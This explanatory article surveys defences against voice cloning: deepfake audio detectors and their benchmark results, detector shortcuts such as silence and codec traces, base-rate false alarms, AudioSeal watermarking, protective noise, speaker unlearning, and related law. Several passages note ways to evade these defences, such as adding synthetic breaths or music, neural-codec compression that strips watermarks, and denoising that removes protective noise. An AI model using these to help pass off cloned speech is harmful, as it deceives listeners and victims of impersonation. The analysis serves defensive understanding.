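Other defences against voice cloning work on the recordings or on the generators. Detectors classify speech as real or synthetic, and watermarks label synthetic speech as a system produces it. Protective noise and speaker unlearning aim to prevent cloning.

### How a detector scores a recording

Most current detectors start from a self-supervised speech model such as wav2vec 2.0 or WavLM. Ge, Wang and Yamagishi (2026), in *What Do Deepfake Audio Detectors Hear?*, describe the standard design. The encoder produces a vector $\mathbf{h}_t$ for each of the $T$ frames, the detector averages these vectors, and a linear layer turns the average into a score for "real" and a score for "fake":

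$$\bar{\mathbf{h}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{h}_t, \qquad \mathbf{s} = W\bar{\mathbf{h}} + \mathbf{b}$$

The second formula describes a linear probe, but developers usually retrain the encoder as well. Averaging can dilute a brief glitch, so many detectors replace this last stage with a larger network. A common choice is AASIST, which relates different moments and frequency bands to one another.

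Researchers usually report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where a detector wrongly flags the same percentage of real clips as it misses of fake ones. Suppose five real clips get "fake" scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7, and five fake clips get 0.5, 0.8, 0.85, 0.9 and 0.95. With a threshold of 0.6, the detector wrongly flags one real clip and misses one fake, so the equal error rate is 20%. Finding that threshold requires knowing which clips are fake, but in actual use someone has to set it beforehand.

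### ASVspoof 5 and newer challenges

ASVspoof is a series of public competitions for detectors. The fifth edition used 138,688 real and 542,086 fake test recordings based on audiobooks read by volunteers (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024, *ASVspoof 5*). The people who built the fakes could test them against several detectors and adjust their generators. The organisers also passed recordings through codecs and applied filters designed to mislead detectors.

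RawNet2 and AASIST, two detectors that had done well in earlier editions, had equal error rates of 36.0% and 29.1%. The best entry trained only on the supplied data reached 8.6%, and the best entry allowed to use outside data and pre-trained speech models reached 2.6%.

However, this winning system accepted every fake at the threshold the organisers had set in advance, because its scores ran from 0 to 1 and the threshold was meant for a different scale. Rescaling the scores would fix this, but the problem does not show up in the equal error rate.

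Newer systems do better on the same test. The company Neural Defend reports an equal error rate of 0.14% in *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), though the model's training did not follow the challenge rules. *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) reports 3.60% overall, but the rate varies widely between generators. Newer generators are not always harder to detect, since the rate was 0.48% for XTTS, published in 2024, and 7.74% for the older YourTTS.

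Two challenges in 2026 used more recent generators. *RADAR Challenge 2026* (Luong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on speech from ten systems, including ElevenLabs and Qwen3-TTS, in English, Mandarin, Japanese and Vietnamese. It also added noise, echo, music and compression to many recordings. The best equal error rate was 5.10%. A public detector built on wav2vec 2.0 and AASIST and trained on ASVspoof 2019 data had a rate of 42.6%. About 43% of the fakes used stock voices from commercial services, so the test covers synthetic speech in general, not only clones.

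The other challenge, *AT-ADD* (Xie, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), tested detectors on 26 generators absent from the training data. The best system's F1 scores for real and fake speech averaged 90.7%, and the runner-up's averaged 86.7%. All the top systems used self-supervised speech models.

### Recordings from the wild

Benchmark results have long overstated how well detectors work on fakes that people encounter online. When *Does Audio Deepfake Detection Generalize?* (2022) tested detectors on real-world deepfakes, their equal error rates rose by about 200% to 1,000%. Adding more ASVspoof data to the training set didn't help.

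*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) repeated this kind of test with 56.5 hours of audio in 42 languages. The recordings came from social media and from users of a deepfake-checking site, who had flagged them as suspicious in 2024. Three open detectors had AUCs of 0.99 to 1.00 on their original benchmarks but 0.43 to 0.58 on these recordings (guessing gives 0.5).

Retraining the open models on 60% of the collection raised their accuracy on the rest to between 82% and 86%. But retraining probably exposed them to many of the same generators that appear in the test portion, so the gain is weak evidence that they would detect fakes from future generators. The best commercial detector reached 89%, though this may be too high because the researchers labelled some recordings as fake only if at least two commercial detectors agreed. Background music, which anyone making a fake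 can easily add, lowered the retrained models' accuracy by about 18% and caused them to miss more fakes.

### Silence, codecs and other shortcuts

A detector can learn any difference between the real and fake recordings in its training data, including ones unrelated to speech synthesis. In ASVspoof 2019, real recordings have longer silences at the start and end than fakes do. In *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?*, Elabid and Arar (2026) measured the effect of this difference by training a small classifier on each of WavLM's 12 layers, then trimming the silence from only the test recordings. The equal error rate rose by 6.3 to 19.9 percentage points, depending on the layer.

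This shortcut is much less useful outside ASVspoof 2019. Elabid and Arar cite an analysis of two other speech encoders in which silence explained 13–14% of the difference between real and fake speech in ASVspoof 2019, but at most 0.5% in recordings from the wild. At three layers, training on trimmed audio also reduced errors on untrimmed recordings from the wild. Wei and colleagues also used ASVspoof 2019 to find their circuits for fake speech, so those circuits may partly detect silence.

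The organisers of ASVspoof 5 removed silence from the start and end of the test recordings, but pauses within the speech remain. *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?* (Staněk, Jirmusová and colleagues, 2026) compared three WavLM-based detectors on ASVspoof 5. The team used integrated gradients to find the moments that most affected each score, and three researchers labelled those moments in 100 recordings. AASIST seemed to depend on silence and background sound. CA-MHFA depended on individual speech sounds such as "s", and SLS on word boundaries and missing frequencies.

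They then altered the presumed cues in the full test set. For silence, they replaced most of each non-speech vector with the average for silence in real recordings. For speech sounds, they replaced the vectors of loud frames with those of their neighbours. Each cell gives the equal error rate, then the share of fakes accepted at the detector's original threshold.

| Change | AASIST | CA-MHFA | SLS |
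|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1% / 4.1% | 5.3% / 5.3% | 4.0% / 4.0% |
| Silence replaced | 5.1% / 99.99% | 5.3% / 5.5% | 4.5% / 47.0% |
| Loud speech sounds smoothed | 17.8% / 22.4% | 5.2% / 5.1% | 4.0% / 5.6% |

Replacing the silence made AASIST accept almost every fake, so its scores depend on silence. But its equal error rate rose by only one point, so it still separated most fakes from real speech and only needed a new threshold. The evidence on CA-MHFA is weaker. It supposedly relies on speech sounds, but smoothing the loud ones had no effect on it. Staněk and colleagues suggest that CA-MHFA switched to other consonants and word boundaries. The test may also have missed the detector's main cues, since consonants such as "s" are often quieter than vowels.

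All three detectors tended to misclassify heavily compressed real speech as fake. They also often treated natural breathing as a sign of real speech, so convincing synthetic breaths can help fake speech pass as real. Combining their scores lowered the equal error rate only from 4.0% for the best detector to 3.8%.

Neural codecs cause a related problem, because many generators use them to produce speech and other software uses them to compress real speech. In *How to Label Resynthesized Audio* (2026), two detectors had equal error rates of 8–9% on ASVspoof 5 but 31–45% on two test sets made with neural codecs. Training on such recordings lowered the error rates on those two sets to 10–22%, but the retrained detectors did worse than guessing on ASVspoof 5. They had learned the traces of particular codecs, so they might also flag a real person's call that passed through one of those codecs.

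Detectors make similar errors on real speech that a neural network has cleaned up. One detector tested in *AUDDT* (2025) classified 82% of such recordings as fake.

Ge and colleagues muted one frequency band at a time to find which ones detectors use. On fake speech, a detector built on XLS-R, a multilingual relative of wav2vec 2.0, did worst without the band below 800 hertz. One built on Whisper's encoder did worst without the band between 7,200 and 8,000 hertz. Traditional phone lines carry only about 300 to 3,400 hertz, so the Whisper-based detector would lose its most useful band on such a call.

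Equal error rates in this study were between 3% and 10% on generators represented in the training data, but between 37% and 50% on an unseen generator of podcast-style speech. Shortcuts could plausibly explain such failures, because a new generator may not leave the traces that the detector learned. Speaking style could also contribute, since the training data was mostly neutral, read speech.

A pooled error rate can hide these weaknesses. *Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize* (2025) describes a stricter test that pairs each family of generators with several kinds of real speech and reports the results for each pair separately.

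### A million calls with 100 fakes

As with OpenAI's check for imitated voices, most alarms can be false if fakes are rare. Suppose a phone company checks a million calls, of which 100 use a cloned voice, with a detector that misses 2% of fakes and wrongly flags 2% of real calls. It catches 98 fakes but also flags 19,998 of the 999,900 real calls. The share of flagged calls that are fake is

$$\frac{98}{98 + 19{,}998} \approx 0.5\%$$

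or about one in 205. Lowering both error rates to 0.14%, the best result on ASVspoof 5, would still leave about 1,400 false alarms, or roughly 14 for every fake.

King (2026) concludes in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* that every detector will label some genuine speech as fake. The harm from these false alarms depends on how common fakes are and on what happens after an alarm. If a bank checks only suspicious transfer requests, and 100 out of 1,000 are fake, a detector with a 2% error rate flags 98 fakes and 18 real customers. The bank could then run a second check, such as calling the customer back, but automatically blocking calls across a whole phone network would be impractical.

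### How AudioSeal marks speech

A watermark is a faint signal that software can find but people can't hear. Meta's AudioSeal adds one to speech after a generator has produced it. San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking*, trained two networks together, one to create the mark and one to detect it:

1. The watermark generator takes one second of speech $\mathbf{s}$, or 16,000 samples, and outputs a watermark $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ of the same length. The marked speech is $\mathbf{s}_w = \mathbf{s} + \boldsymbol{\delta}$.
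2. The training procedure picks short stretches of the marked speech and replaces most of them with the original sound, silence or another recording. The detector has to learn where the mark remains.
3. The procedure then edits the audio, for example with filters, noise, echo or MP3 compression, so that the mark learns to survive such changes.
4. The detector estimates, for every sample, the probability that the mark is present. Training penalises wrong estimates.
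5. Further penalties keep the mark inaudible. One compares its loudness with that of the speech at the same moment and in the same frequency band, because louder sounds hide quieter ones there.

Listeners rated speech marked with AudioSeal 77.1 out of 100, compared with 80.5 for the originals. AudioSeal can also hide a 16-bit message that identifies the model version.

The detector judges a whole recording by averaging its estimates, and by default it reports a watermark if the average exceeds 0.5. If someone inserts three seconds of cloned speech into a ten-second real recording, the average may be only about 0.3. The estimates for individual samples would still show where the clone is.

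False alarms matter for watermark detectors too. San Roman and colleagues give the example of a platform that receives a billion clips a day. If the detector wrongly flags one clip in a thousand, the platform has to review about a million clips every day.

### When watermarks disappear

In their own tests, San Roman and colleagues detected the AudioSeal watermark almost perfectly after a wide range of edits. Wen, Innuganti and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, independently tested nine watermarks, including AudioSeal, against 22 kinds of distortion. These included compression, added noise, playing the sound aloud and re-recording it, and processing with generative models. None of the watermarks withstood every kind of distortion.

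In *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking*, Juvela (2026) set each detector to flag 1% of unmarked recordings. AudioSeal's detector found its watermark in every recording after MP3, Opus or Vorbis compression, and in 81.7% of recordings after added reverberation. After compression with four newer neural codecs, the rate fell to between 0.9% and 2.2%, close to the 1% expected without a watermark.

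The codecs probably remove the mark because their few codes leave little room for details that people can't hear, and a watermark consists of such details. If calling apps adopt these codecs, ordinary calls could lose their marks without anyone trying to remove them.

Juvela trained a new watermark to survive two of the four codecs. Its detection rates were 80% and 84% after those two, and 63% and 77% after the other two. But it survived reverberation in only 25% of recordings, so it isn't a complete replacement for AudioSeal.

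A missing watermark doesn't show that a recording is real. Processing may have removed the mark, the generator may never have added one, or the person checking may have used a detector for a different watermark. People who run an open generator can also switch off the marking if it is a separate step.

Finding a watermark is better evidence of cloning, but it isn't proof. AudioSeal's generator accepts any speech and its code is public, so someone could watermark a genuine recording to make it look fake.

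### Protective noise

People can also try to make their recordings harder to clone before they publish them. Tools such as AntiFake and SafeSpeech add noise that people barely notice but that interferes with voice cloning. One way to compute such noise is to look for a small change $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ that moves the output of a speaker encoder $E$ as far as possible from its original value:

$$\max_{\boldsymbol{\delta}}\; \lVert E(\mathbf{x}+\boldsymbol{\delta}) - E(\mathbf{x})\rVert \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert\boldsymbol{\delta}\rVert \leq \varepsilon$$

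The limit $\varepsilon$ keeps the noise quiet. If the protection works, the recording $\mathbf{x}$ still sounds like the speaker to people, but the cloning system produces a different voice.

*De-AntiFake* (2025) found that attackers can remove much of this protective noise with existing clean-up methods, although the remaining distortion still made the clones worse. A new method, which cleans the recording and then uses its phonemes to bring it closer to natural speech, weakened the protection further.

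Denoising also worked against the noise that Djanibekov and colleagues computed to defeat refusals, but in that case it helped the defender rather than the attacker. An attacker who has copied a protected recording can also wait for a better clean-up method, because the speaker can't update that copy. Recordings that are already online without protection can still be used for cloning.

### Making a generator forget a voice

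Speaker unlearning changes a generator so that it no longer imitates certain people. Deleting their recordings from the training data isn't enough, because a modern generator can clone a voice from a short sample even if that voice wasn't in its training data. *Do Not Mimic My Voice* (2025) therefore defines the goal by the model's output. The model must say the requested words in a different voice when the sample comes from a speaker it should forget, but still copy the voice of a speaker it should retain.

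The replacement voice also mustn't reveal the original speaker. If the model only raised the pitch, a user could lower it again and recover the original voice. A fixed replacement could show that the sample came from someone on the list.

Earlier methods required retraining and covered only speakers in the training data. *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard* (Lee, Shin and Lee, 2026) instead steers activations while the model runs. The method suppresses the features that identify the speaker and is meant to preserve prosody and emotion. It also works for speakers outside the training data.

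Both approaches suit a company that runs its own generator. The company would need a voice sample from everyone who opts out, and would have to check that people with similar voices can still use the service. Neither protects much against misuse of downloadable generators, because users can leave out the steering or keep a copy from before the retraining.

### The law on synthetic voices

In February 2024, weeks after the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire, the US Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. Robocallers who use them therefore generally need the recipient's prior consent, as they do for recorded messages.

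The European Union's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio to mark the output in a form that software can detect. People and organisations that publish deepfakes must disclose that the content is artificial, with lighter duties for satire and art. The law as adopted in 2024 set both duties to start on August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a grace period on marking for systems already on the market. The Act requires marks to be as robust as is technically feasible, and Juvela's results show how much robustness currently depends on the codec.

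Some US states also protect a person's voice directly. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, covers imitations of a voice as well as actual recordings. It also applies to suppliers of tools whose main purpose is to produce unauthorised copies. The NO FAKES Act, which members of Congress reintroduced in April 2025, proposed a federal right over digital replicas of a person's voice and likeness.
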